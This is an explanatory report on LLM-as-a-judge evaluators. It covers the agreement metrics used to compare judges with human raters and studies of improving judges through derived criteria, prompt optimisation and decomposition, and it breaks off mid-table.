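# Instructing or training judge models: how to make automatic evaluators agree with people

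## What a judge model is and how its agreement with people is measured

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other language models in place of a person. Developers often need to know whether a new version of a chatbot writes better answers than the old one, or how often a system breaks its own rules. A program can check some outputs by running a piece of code or comparing a number with the known answer. For most open-ended writing no such program exists, and paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and was the first systematic study of it, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the main judge.

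The saving is useful only if the judge's verdicts resemble those people would have given. Writing better instructions or training the judge on human labels may increase this agreement, and any comparison of the two methods depends on how agreement is measured.

### Inputs, outputs and places to adapt a judge

A judge model receives a task (such as a user's question), one or two responses to it, and written instructions for assessing them. In pairwise judging, it compares two responses and picks the better one or returns a tie. In pointwise judging, it gives a single response a score, perhaps from 1 to 10, or a label such as pass or fail. Either format can include a reference answer for comparison.

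Zheng and colleagues point out that pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared, while pointwise scores can miss small differences and may drift if the judge model changes. Pairwise verdicts also depend on the order of the responses. When they showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it gave a consistent verdict on 65% of them, while Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent on 24%. To correct for this, they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same response won both times.

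An evaluator can adapt a judge in four ways. The most accessible is to edit the instruction text, which may state the criteria (the separate qualities to assess) and combine them into a rubric, often with a description of each score. The second is to add worked examples to the prompt. In the 2023 study, three examples raised GPT-4's consistency across answer orders from 65% to 77.5% and made each call four times as expensive, though the researchers cautioned that consistent verdicts need not be accurate. The third is to leave the judge unchanged and add a fitted layer, a small statistical model that turns the judge's outputs into predictions of human labels. The fourth is to train the model on examples of judgements, which changes its weights and produces a fine-tuned judge. A general-purpose model that works from written instructions alone is called a prompted judge.

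Training-free calibration changes a judge model's instructions, criteria or examples but not its weights. "Training-free" means only that the evaluator does no further training. The general-purpose models behind prompted judges have usually been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards responses that people preferred. Zheng and colleagues gave this as the reason such models already agree well with people. A prompted judge therefore draws on many human preference labels that others collected for another purpose.

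"Calibration" is also ambiguous. In this report it means bringing a judge's scores into line with human scores. In much of statistics and machine learning it means that stated probabilities match frequencies. For example, 80% of the verdicts a judge gives with 80% confidence should be right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) uses the word in this probabilistic sense, and *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested 14 models for it with measures such as expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A judge can be calibrated in one sense but not the other. If it agrees with people on 60% of items and always reports 60% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated in the probabilistic sense but still a poor substitute for a person. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) treats alignment with human ratings and probabilistic calibration as separate goals.

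### Accuracy, correlation and agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which the judge and the person give the same label. When the human label is treated as correct, this share is called accuracy or exact match.

For numerical scores, researchers more often report a correlation. Pearson's *r* measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Rank correlations, such as Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau, measure how similarly two raters order the same items. Neither kind is affected by a constant offset, so a judge that marks every essay two points too low can still have a perfect correlation. This offset is harmless when ranking systems but serious when scores are compared with a pass mark, so *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning under German law, also reports the average size of the judge's errors and its agreement on pass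 or fail.

A judge model that scores consistently may still disagree with people. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score each of 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared the results with the average of nine human raters. LLaMA-3-8B repeated exactly the same score on 97.3% of answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human average and were on average 23 points above it. Disagreement among the raters is very unlikely to explain this, since their scores correlated with one another at 0.967.

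Raw agreement has a defect of its own when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose people pass 90 of 100 answers and a judge passes all 100. They agree on 90 answers, which sounds impressive, yet the judge has not told a single good answer from a bad one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two raters kept their overall label frequencies but assigned labels independently. pₑ is calculated by multiplying the two raters' frequencies for each label and adding the products. In the example, both say "pass" by chance with probability 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9, and both say "fail" with probability 0.1 × 0 = 0. So pₑ is 0.9, the same as pₒ, and kappa is zero. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose a second judge fails ten answers, including six of the ten that people failed. Its raw agreement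 is 92%, barely higher than the first judge's 90%, but its pₑ is 0.82 and its kappa is 0.56.

Kappa can therefore differ greatly between datasets on which raters agree equally often. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows this with two examiners who rate 60 eyes and agree on 88% of them. Kappa is 0.18 when nearly all the agreed ratings are "yes" and 0.77 when they split evenly between "yes" and "no". Krippendorff's alpha, a related coefficient that allows for more than two raters and for missing ratings, behaves similarly. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, coded texts from 14 political science studies. In four of these, where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, the three coders agreed with one another more than 85% of the time, but alpha was below 0.45. Nakamura et al.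 note that with only 100 texts per study, changing a single label can change alpha substantially.

Because of this sensitivity, some researchers reject kappa for choosing judges. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that kappa measures consistency between two raters, but someone who trusts the reference labels wants to know how well the judge detects each class. They recommend balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positives and the share of negatives that the judge labels correctly. The judge that passes everything scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

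The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two judges. In one case from Collot and colleagues, people had marked 8.3% of 1,000 responses as violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other responses, while judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B scores higher on accuracy (0.90 to 0.85) and on kappa calculated from the same counts (0.42 to 0.38), but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75). Collot and colleagues prefer A because they want to compare how often different models misbehave, and A shrinks the true differences between models less. Their argument is good for that purpose but weaker where the labels are themselves opinions. It also applies differently to pairwise judging, where the two labels are usually about equally common.

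### Why people are the yardstick, and why they are not a ceiling

A kappa of 0.5 between a model and people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with one another on the same task. It is poor if they reach 0.9, but may be as good as anyone could ask if they reach 0.4. When no independent truth exists, agreement between people is the only evidence that the labels record something shared rather than noise. Nakamura and colleagues found that models agreed better with people on tasks where people agreed better with one another. On the seven tasks where their coders agreed better, the human alpha averaged 0.61, and 12 of the 13 models tested reached between 0.47 and 0.64 with the humans. On the other seven tasks, the human figure was 0.28, and the same 12 models reached between 0.29 and 0.44. Rewriting the coding rules can also change how well people agree. When the team did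 this for one task, agreement among the same three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

A judge can agree with human labels more often than people agree with each other, especially when the target is a majority vote or an average. Suppose that every item has a better and a worse label, and that each person independently picks the better one 80% of the time. Two people then agree on 68% of items. The majority of three people is right on about 90%. A fourth, equally accurate person agrees with that majority on 74% of items, and a judge that always picked the better label would agree with it on about 90%. These rates are higher because combining several people's labels reduces the effect of individual errors on the target.

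Real data show the same effect. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four annotators and a judge labelled 168 images. The judge's weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each annotator, close to the annotators' average of 0.53 with one another. Its kappa with their majority label was 0.73, higher than that of any pair of annotators. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that people comparing the persuasiveness of arguments agreed with each other 56% of the time, while a judge agreed with their majority 72% of the time. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), on the quality of scientific figures, warns against calling such a result superhuman, because agreement with an average and agreement between two individuals are different quantities. Its automatic rater came within one point of the average human score on 93.4% of items, while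 two human raters came within one point of each other on 71.5%.

A fair comparison measures the judge and the people against the same target. One can correlate each person's ratings with the average of the other people's ratings, which gives the level of a typical annotator, and check whether the judge does as well. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) also uses a higher reference point, the correlation that an ideal rater with no noise of its own could reach, and estimates it as the square root of the reliability of the averaged ratings. Because this estimate comes from a finite sample, a good judge may occasionally score above it.

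When people disagree, how their labels are combined matters just as much. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items and with the majority on 51%.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical test of whether replacing a human label with a judge's lowers agreement. They repeatedly draw a panel of human labels for each item, replace one label with the judge's, and compare Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if the swap does not lower agreement by more than a small margin; by default, disagreement on a panel of three may grow by at most a tenth. A judge that agrees with people better than they agree with each other raises alpha and passes easily. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with the default prompt, and in 95 when each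 used the best of five prompting techniques. The outcome depended mainly on the task. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues advise against running it where human alpha is below 0.2, because there is then too little agreement to preserve. The persuasiveness labels in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, with an alpha of 0.118, fall below that threshold.

### How the measure changes the verdict

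In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) applied two tests in turn to 54 models. The models compared 1,994 answers from question-answering systems with reference answers and scored each 0, 0.5 or 1, as three trained annotators had done. A model passed the first test if its scores had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the human average, and 36 did. The second test compared a model's average kappa with the individual annotators to the average kappa among the annotators themselves, which was 0.801. The top tier had 27 models, of which 23 fell within one standard deviation of the human mean and four scored above that range, though the highest kappa was only 0.813. Han and colleagues call these four "super-consistent" and leave open whether they are more reliable than a single annotator or miss distinctions on which people reasonably differ.

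GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.818 and a kappa of 0.728, was among the nine models that dropped out between the tests. The study concludes that correlation is not enough. This is right in principle, because a uniformly harsh judge can correlate almost perfectly with people, but the study's own results support it less strongly. The 27 models in the top tier are exactly the 27 with the highest correlations, so raising the correlation threshold from 0.80 to 0.825 would have selected the same set. The number of models in the top tier also depends on how wide a range is counted as human variation. Half a standard deviation gives 18 models and 1.96 standard deviations gives 33, and the estimate of human variation is based on only three pairs of annotators.

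Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report a far larger gap between raw agreement and kappa in *Reliability without Validity*. They ran 21 judges, including the leading models of April 2026 with their built-in reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum, on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, the set of conversations built by Zheng and colleagues, every judge's kappa was between 34 and 41 percentage points below its raw agreement. A judge with 85% agreement typically had a kappa of about 0.48.

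Chance correction explains only part of the drop from 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.48. The study puts chance agreement on MT-Bench at about a third, and with that value Cohen's formula turns 85% into 0.78. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, as the example of the 100 answers shows, so the study's explanation that they raise it is wrong. Most of the rest of the drop, from 0.78 to 0.48, seems to come from items that people called a tie, which the raw figure leaves out and kappa appears to count. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to roughly 65% agreement over all items. Zheng and colleagues had earlier found a similar gap. On first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time without ties and 66% with them, while the experts agreed with each other 81% and 63% of the time. A figure like "85% agreement" may therefore cover only the easier part of a dataset.

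Kappa is also zero when the correct label never varies, however good the judge is. This would have happened in the same experiment with RewardBench, a collection of preferred and rejected responses, because a standard loading program for this kind of test always puts the preferred response first, which makes "first" the correct label for every item. Norman and colleagues instead randomised the order, as the benchmark's official script does, and obtained kappa values from 0.62 to 0.90.

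Their third benchmark, JudgeBench, uses labels that record which answer is objectively correct, in mathematics and coding among other subjects, whereas MT-Bench's labels record which answer people preferred. The 21 judges' kappas range from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Three successive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, score 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench, but all score 0.45 or 0.46 on MT-Bench. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

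The judges' scores are crowded together partly because experts often disagree with one another. If experts agree on 63% of MT-Bench items with ties included, and chance agreement is about a third, their kappa is around 0.45, which most of the judges already match. This disagreement doesn't limit scores on questions with objectively correct answers, where a judge's ability to solve the problem matters more. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when its prompt included a reference answer that it had worked out separately. A higher score on JudgeBench is good evidence that a judge can recognise a sound proof or a working program. Measuring whether the judge has also moved closer to people's preferences about tone, length or helpfulness requires labels from people.

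## The case for better instructions: deriving scoring criteria from a few labelled examples

Human labels can be used both to measure a judge and to find what its instructions left out. In 2023 a typical judge prompt named a quality and a scale, such as the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, but did not explain what separates a 3 from a 4, or whether a missing fact should lower the score more than a clumsy sentence. The people who supplied the labels usually had a guideline or settled habits to go by. Those who favour better instructions conclude that much of the disagreement between judges and people comes from leaving the standard unstated, and that the remedy is to write it down. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, call the problem "insufficient prompting" and describe written criteria as a consensus between people and the model.

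At the drug company AstraZeneca, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, had five experts and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the same 30 answers from a research assistant. On completeness, the judge differed from the experts' majority seven times and was stricter every time. In four of the seven, it withheld full marks because a results table lacked one column. In two of those four, an expert had noted the missing column and still marked the answer complete. The judge followed the exact wording of its instructions, while the experts considered whether the answer was useful. A more capable model would not necessarily agree with the experts more often, because the prompt contained nothing about which omissions they considered acceptable.

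Written criteria also work with models whose weights are closed, because they change only the prompt. Anyone can read the criteria, correct a clause they disagree with, or update it when a policy changes, which nobody can do with adjusted weights.

Liu and colleagues prefer to infer scoring criteria from experts' labels rather than ask the experts to write them, because experts can grade examples separately and their grades are easier to check and merge than drafts of a guideline. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people writing automatic checks for model outputs, gives another reason. Its participants kept changing their criteria as they graded, which the study calls "criteria drift". Five participants added criteria when they met new kinds of bad output and also reinterpreted existing ones to fit the model's behaviour. People who discover their standard by grading cannot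 write it down in advance. Criteria drift also complicates inferring criteria from labels, since the first grades in a batch may follow a different standard from the last.

### How AutoCalibrate finds its criteria

AutoCalibrate, the method of Liu and colleagues, treats the choice of criteria as a search. Experts first score a labelled set, written D*. The aim is then to find the text C that makes the judge's scores follow theirs most closely:

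C* = arg max f(ŝ(C), s)

Here s is the experts' scores on D*, ŝ(C) is the scores the judge gives the same items when its prompt contains the criteria C, and f is a measure of correlation. The rest of the prompt stays fixed. Because f is a correlation, the search does not penalise criteria that make the judge score every item too low by the same amount.

Nobody can try every possible text, so AutoCalibrate uses GPT-4 to draft candidate criteria. It draws a few labelled examples at random from D* and prompts GPT-4 to infer the rule behind their scores. The criteria should be general and concise but still lead a reader to the same scores. Repeating this with different examples, different numbers of examples and some randomness in the model's output gives a varied pool. For news summaries, Liu and colleagues used five sample sizes from 4 to 12, four random draws of each size and three drafts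 per draw, which makes 60 drafts for each quality scored.

GPT-4 then scores the labelled set with each draft in its prompt, and the procedure keeps the drafts whose scores correlate best with the experts'. For each of these, it collects the items on which GPT-4 and the experts disagreed strongly. It shows GPT-4 the draft with one, two or four of these items and asks for a better version. GPT-4 may modify or paraphrase the criteria, add a missing rule or make any other useful change. With the settings for summaries, this produces 24 revisions of each draft. Finally, the procedure tests the revised and unrevised criteria on the labelled set and selects the version with the highest correlation.

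Liu and colleagues print one criterion before and after this revision, for the fluency of summaries in NewsRoom, a collection of news articles. In shortened form:

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High | Captures the tone and style of the article | Also uses "the correct genre and format", so not a list of bullet points |
| Medium (3) | Avoids repetition; captures tone and style | Minimises repetition; attempts the right tone, style and format, with some lapses |
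| Low (1 or 2) | Fails to capture tone and style | Also uses the wrong genre or format |

The revision raised the Spearman correlation with the experts from 0.62 to 0.64. The gain is small, but the method picked up a rule that few people would guess. GPT-4 used items that it had scored differently from the experts to infer that a bulleted summary should lose marks for fluency.

### What the criteria added

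Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 with and without the chosen criteria, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. They also tested smaller models that others had trained as evaluators. The table gives average Spearman correlations with expert scores.

| Material | GPT-4, no criteria | GPT-4 with AutoCalibrate | Best trained evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsRoom (news summaries) | 0.578 | 0.638 | BARTScore, 0.619 |
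| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.493 | 0.529 | UniEval, 0.474 |
| SFRES and SFHOT (sentences written from structured data) | 0.344 | 0.382 | UniEval, 0.282 |
| QAGS (factual consistency of summaries) | 0.643 | 0.703 | UniEval, 0.575 |

The criteria helped on all four kinds of material, by between 0.036 and 0.060. The last column is weaker evidence for instructions over training than it appears, because BARTScore and UniEval are much smaller models than GPT-4, which beat them on three of the four rows even without criteria. Neither smaller model had learned from human judgements. Liu and colleagues report that UniEval was trained on synthetic labels and BARTScore on documents from the relevant field. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a large model trained on human preference data would have done.

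Most of the improvement came from drafting and selecting criteria, before the revision step. Without revision, the average on NewsRoom was 0.614, so the earlier steps supplied about 60% of the gain there. They supplied about 65% on the structured-data sentences and 74% on QAGS. Also asking GPT-4 to follow a list of evaluation steps made no difference on SummEval, where the average was 0.523 either way. Liu and colleagues suggest that such steps mostly restate the criteria, because judging prose is not a chain of reasoning the way solving an equation is.

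Selection mattered because some drafts did not help. One draft for judging the relevance of SummEval summaries described each score from 1 to 5. Scoring with it gave a correlation of 0.52 with the experts, slightly below the 0.532 that GPT-4 reached with no criteria. Another draft, which listed the general features of a good summary, reached 0.56. Neither style was reliably better across the whole pool, so picking the better draft required labels to test them on.

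That also affects how to read the study's most attractive finding, that 8 to 12 examples were enough. GPT-4 saw that many when it wrote each draft, but ranking the drafts, finding the disagreements and choosing the winner relied on labels from the whole of D*. Someone with only a dozen labels would have had no dependable way to choose among the drafts.

The same step is the weak point of the evidence, because AutoCalibrate ranks its candidates by their correlation on D*, and Liu and colleagues describe no separate test set. If the reported correlations were measured on the data used to select the criteria, they are too high, since the lead of the best of 60 or more candidates is partly luck. The baseline without criteria had no such advantage. The gains appear on every quality in all the datasets, so luck is unlikely to explain them entirely, but their size is uncertain.

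Liu and colleagues presented the method at a conference in May 2024. They used the original GPT-4 as the judge, which several generations of models have since replaced. Later researchers used the same idea with different search methods.

### Rewriting judge prompts automatically

Researchers now call this kind of search automatic prompt optimisation. A program runs a prompt on labelled data, a language model uses the errors to write a new prompt, and the program keeps the new prompt if the score improves. Two widely used general tools are GEPA and TextGrad. GEPA keeps a population of prompts that do well on different examples and uses a model to analyse their failures. TextGrad turns a model's written criticism into edits.

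In *SPEAR*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that such tools get too little information about the pattern in a judge's errors. The team, at LinkedIn, wanted to improve the judges that check the company's AI systems. In their method, an agent based on GPT-5.4 rewrites the prompt of a GPT-4o judge. The agent can score the current prompt on the labelled data, write and run Python code on the results, replace the prompt, or stop. If a new prompt lowers agreement on the validation rows, the program restores the best earlier one.

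One of the judges uses five labels to rate whether an assistant that searches a memory of past conversations used the right tools. With the original prompt its kappa was 0.20, because it put most of the rarer cases into the most common class. The agent counted how often the judge confused each pair of labels, read a few examples from the worst pair, and rewrote the definitions of those two labels. It then repeated this for the next pair. Successive rewrites raised kappa to 0.34, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and the run ended at 0.976. This was the best of five runs, but the worst still reached 0.86. On the same task, TextGrad told the judge to reason more carefully about the choice of tools instead of clarifying the labels, and kappa reached only 0.694.

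A second case concerns a judge that checks whether LinkedIn's recruiting assistant has correctly recorded the location of a job. The agent found that most errors involved phrases about commuting distance. It then checked whether the recruiter had named a city, and discovered that people had passed some records that made no geographical sense, such as a commutable distance to "US/EMEA". The new prompt accepted only places the recruiter had stated and listed invalid commuting limits as a reason to fail. This seems to conflict with the labels on those records, yet kappa rose from 0.035 to 0.76 in this run. An advantage of working in words is that the search exposed the conflict between the labels and the rule, so someone at the company could now decide which was wrong.

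Results vary a great deal from run to run, so Lu and colleagues repeated the optimisation seven times for three of the recruiting judges. They had 94 labelled rows for analysis and 130 for validation. The table gives the average kappa.

| What the judge checks | TextGrad | GEPA | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound inference | 0.640 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
| Employment type | −0.047 | 0.461 | 0.562 |
| Job location | 0.159 | 0.260 | 0.483 |

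TextGrad was at a disadvantage because it used GPT-4o to write its criticism, while the other two used GPT-5.4. The average for job location is far below the 0.76 of the best-known run, and also below the 0.74 that Lu and colleagues give as the ceiling set by agreement between annotators. These figures come from the validation rows used to choose the prompt, and on one of the three tasks a tuned prompt did much worse on held-out rows. But SPEAR also did well on a public test with separate data, in which the model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types. It raised kappa from 0.791 to 0.927, while GEPA reached 0.816. That task is classification rather than judging, but it also requires telling similar labels apart.

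The quality of the model writing the instructions matters as much as the procedure. When Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent, the method failed almost completely on some tasks. GPT-5.4 with the same four tools but only a minimal prompt reached a kappa of 0.183 on job location, compared with 0.444 for SPEAR in matched runs.

Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) start from pairwise judging in *CriterAlign*. They use BigCodeReward, a set of coding tasks such as small games and web pages, each with two solutions and a human preference. For a fifth of the data, roughly 950 comparisons, they recorded the judge's choice and its reasons, then used a second model to guess why people had voted as they did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned these records into a short guide to what people care about and what the judge tends to miss or overrate, with general advice and separate advice for each type of task.

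The other 3,785 comparisons served as test data, so this result avoids the doubt about AutoCalibrate's. With no guide, the judge, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B, agreed with people on 60.4% of them. The general advice raised this to 63.3%, and the advice for each type of task to 64.4%. The complete method, which also has the judge compare the solutions on one criterion at a time, reached 66.3%, against 62.2% without the guide. Five published methods that have a model invent criteria for each task, without reference to human choices, scored between 48.1% and 55.0%, all below the judge with no guide. Those methods also score each solution separately, which accounts for a large part of their deficit, but their results suggest that a longer list of plausible criteria can make a judge worse.

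The guide alone produced a solid but fairly small gain of four points. This took several hundred labels, many more than "a few examples" suggests. Li and colleagues did not report how the result changes with fewer labels.

*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested general optimisers on recent judges, using German and English conversations between customers and shopping chatbots. People had rated the chatbots' turns from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The judges were OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-nano and a compressed version of Google's open Gemma 4, and both began with a prompt that a model had generated from a description of the criteria. Each run presented 500 turns in order and stopped at six points to improve the prompt using only the turns already seen. The judge was therefore always evaluated on turns that had not been used to write its current prompt.

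Besides GEPA, the team tried its own method, which is close to AutoCalibrate. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, wrote six new rubrics and six revisions of the old one. The team tested these and the unchanged prompt on a small set of labelled turns and kept the best. With GPT-5.4-nano as judge, GEPA cut the average error over the whole run by 26% compared with the original prompt, and the rubric method cut it by 27 to 28%. GEPA followed by a search for good worked examples cut it by 33%. With Gemma 4 as judge, the best method was SIMBA, which cut the error by 44%. SIMBA is another general optimiser, and it adds both rules and examples.

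These figures come from runs in which the mix of high and low ratings changed abruptly partway through. Just before the change, the rubric method did even better, with an error 54 to 58% below the original prompt's. Just after it, the rewritten rubrics did 8 to 12% worse than the original prompt, and they recovered only after further rewriting. Kleinkop and colleagues say this is consistent with overspecialised prompts but does not prove it. One plausible explanation is that the rubrics had partly captured which scores were common in the recent data, as well as what deserves a high or low score. Both kinds of knowledge can reduce average error, but only the second is what defenders of written criteria mean by a standard.

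Optimisers can also leave the criteria unchanged and add examples. At AstraZeneca, Granqvist and colleagues used DSPy, a programming toolkit for prompts, to add some of 20 graded answers to the judge's instructions. Agreement on the remaining ten answers rose from 0.80 to 0.86, on a measure that gives half credit for a near miss. With four qualities per answer, that is equivalent to five fewer one-step disagreements in 40 judgements, which is encouraging but could easily be chance. The examples conveyed some of the experts' tolerance without anyone describing it. Across all 30 answers, the judge's strict readings of completeness fell from seven to five.

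### Whether strong judges need the detail

The main objection to writing detailed criteria is that a strong model can already recognise a good summary, so describing one in the prompt changes little. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, using eight datasets with 34 quality criteria in total. They gave each judge three prompts of increasing detail. The generic prompt asked only for a rating of the response's quality from 1 to 5. The next also named a criterion, such as "Logicality", without defining it. The full rubric defined the criterion and described every score. For the logicality of a story, a 1 meant that it was full of absurd things and a 5 that it complied entirely with common sense.

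They also tried a measure that involves no judging prompt at all. Perplexity expresses how predictable a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ))

Here n is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the response, and p(wᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to each token given the task and the preceding tokens. Fluent, conventional writing has low perplexity. If perplexity tracks human ratings as well as a judge's scores do, the judge may agree with people because it tends to score familiar prose highly, not because of its instructions.

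The table gives each model's average Pearson correlation with human ratings. Perplexity is missing for the two OpenAI models.

| Judge | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | 0.295 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | 0.288 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 | 0.289 |
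| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 | – |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | 0.324 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge, naming the criterion added 0.054 and explaining it added 0.001. The full rubric improved the two smallest models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, by more than 0.05 but made Phi-3 worse. On the face of it, a written standard mainly helps weak judges.

The effect of the full rubric varied widely with the kind of material. Compared with the bare name of the criterion, it raised the average correlation from 0.273 to 0.340 on one collection of creative stories, from 0.262 to 0.318 on another, and from 0.349 to 0.392 on step-by-step reasoning. On SummEval the average rose only from 0.369 to 0.376, and on the conversations in Topical-Chat it stayed at 0.426. Criteria about how engaging a text is, such as empathy or surprise, gained the most. The rubric sometimes lowered the correlation,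 as when GPT-4 Turbo judged whether replies in conversation were grounded in the facts supplied and scored 0.365 with the name alone but 0.318 with the rubric.

Perplexity did best on criteria about the text itself, where rubrics helped least. Its correlation with human ratings on these criteria was 0.51, compared with 0.44 for prompted scores. On fluency, the correlation was 0.430 for perplexity and about 0.31 for every prompt. Perplexity was close to useless for groundedness, with correlations between 0.007 and 0.108. A judge's agreement with people about fluency is therefore poor evidence that it is following its rubric, because a model can reach that agreement without seeing a rubric.

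Murugadoss and colleagues' result seems to contradict AutoCalibrate, which also started from a prompt that named the quality and gave a scale. On SummEval, AutoCalibrate's criteria raised the correlation by 0.036, while Murugadoss and colleagues' full rubrics raised it by 0.007. The figures are not strictly comparable, because they use different types of correlation and the second is an average over several models. More importantly, Murugadoss and colleagues copied their rubrics from the guidelines published with each dataset, while AutoCalibrate chose its text from dozens of candidates for its fit to the labels. Annotators do not follow guidelines exactly, so a text fitted to their scores may describe their behaviour better. AutoCalibrate's larger gain may also come partly from choosing and testing on the same data. Neither study can separate these explanations, because neither tested both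 kinds of text on labels that had not been used to choose them.

Defenders of written criteria can accept most of the objection, because their case rests on standards specific to one company, task or group of raters. General qualities such as fluency need little explanation, since a model has learned them in training. The results so far fit this view. Among the criteria AutoCalibrate drafted, shorter ones tended to do better for the fluency and coherence of summaries, and longer ones for factual consistency. SPEAR's largest gains came from defining five labels used only in LinkedIn's system, and a model could not have learned from general training how its annotators treat a commuting distance.

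The objection is right that weaker judges gain more. With CriterAlign's full method, a small model that initially agreed with people on 46.5% of code comparisons gained 14.2 percentage points, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which began at 60.4%, gained 5.9. The stronger model still improved, but none of the three judges in the study was a leading model.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested whether clearer rubrics would bring current judges closer to people if nobody consulted human labels while writing them. The five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Han and Kim split each rubric into clauses and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the ones on which the judges disagreed most. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests before they began the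 evaluation.

On SummEval, the judges agreed more with one another, with Krippendorff's alpha rising by 0.069, but their agreement with the experts did not improve. The Kendall correlation between the five judges' combined score and the expert average fell by 0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and general chat, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the study's criteria. On all three datasets, rewriting the undisputed clauses gave slightly better agreement with people than rewriting the disputed ones, though the differences could be due to chance.

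Across all six versions of the SummEval rubric in the study, from the original guideline to a complete rewrite, the correlation with experts stayed between 0.480 and 0.516. This supports the objection for general qualities, since current judges seem to score coherence and fluency about the same whatever the wording. But wording can still make judgments worse. On the medical conversations, the benchmark's official grading prompt produced clearly lower agreement with physicians than the original criteria in a plainer format (0.619 against 0.681 on a measure of accuracy that weights both verdicts equally). In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 was given a criterion that a response should pass only if it asks no follow-up questions. It correctly explained that the response failed, but then recorded the criterion as met because of how the instructions linked a negative rule to the word "true".

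The same experiment supports deriving criteria from labels, because it removes the labels and keeps nearly everything else the same. When a clause has two possible readings, a model that rewrites it has to choose one, and without human scores it has no evidence of which one the annotators meant. All five judges may then apply the same wrong reading. SPEAR and CriterAlign also used strong models to write the new text, but gave them records of where the judge had disagreed with people, and agreement with people rose.

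We still need an experiment that gives a leading 2026 model criteria derived from labels for an unfamiliar local standard, then measures its agreement with people on a large held-out set. SPEAR used GPT-4o as its judge, Kleinkop and colleagues used small models, and the AstraZeneca test had only ten answers. Han and Kim propose a method that would take less human effort. Their data make it plausible, but they have not tested it. An evaluator would use disagreement between judge models to find ambiguous clauses without human effort, then use a small number of human labels to decide what each clause should mean.

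## The case for decomposition: splitting one judgement into several criteria

A judge with a clear definition of every quality still has to combine those qualities into one verdict. If it is asked only for an overall score, it combines them without showing how, and nobody can tell whether a low score reflects a factual error or an abrupt tone. With decomposition, the judge assesses each criterion separately, and a fixed rule combines the results.

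### From separate answers to one score

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop that accepts returned electronics for 30 days. A fluent reply that invents a 60-day limit may score highly if the rubric only requires replies to be helpful, factual and clear. Suppose an evaluator replaces that rubric with four yes-or-no criteria and uses them to compare this reply (A) with a terse but accurate one (B).

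| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B | Equal weights | Graded weights |
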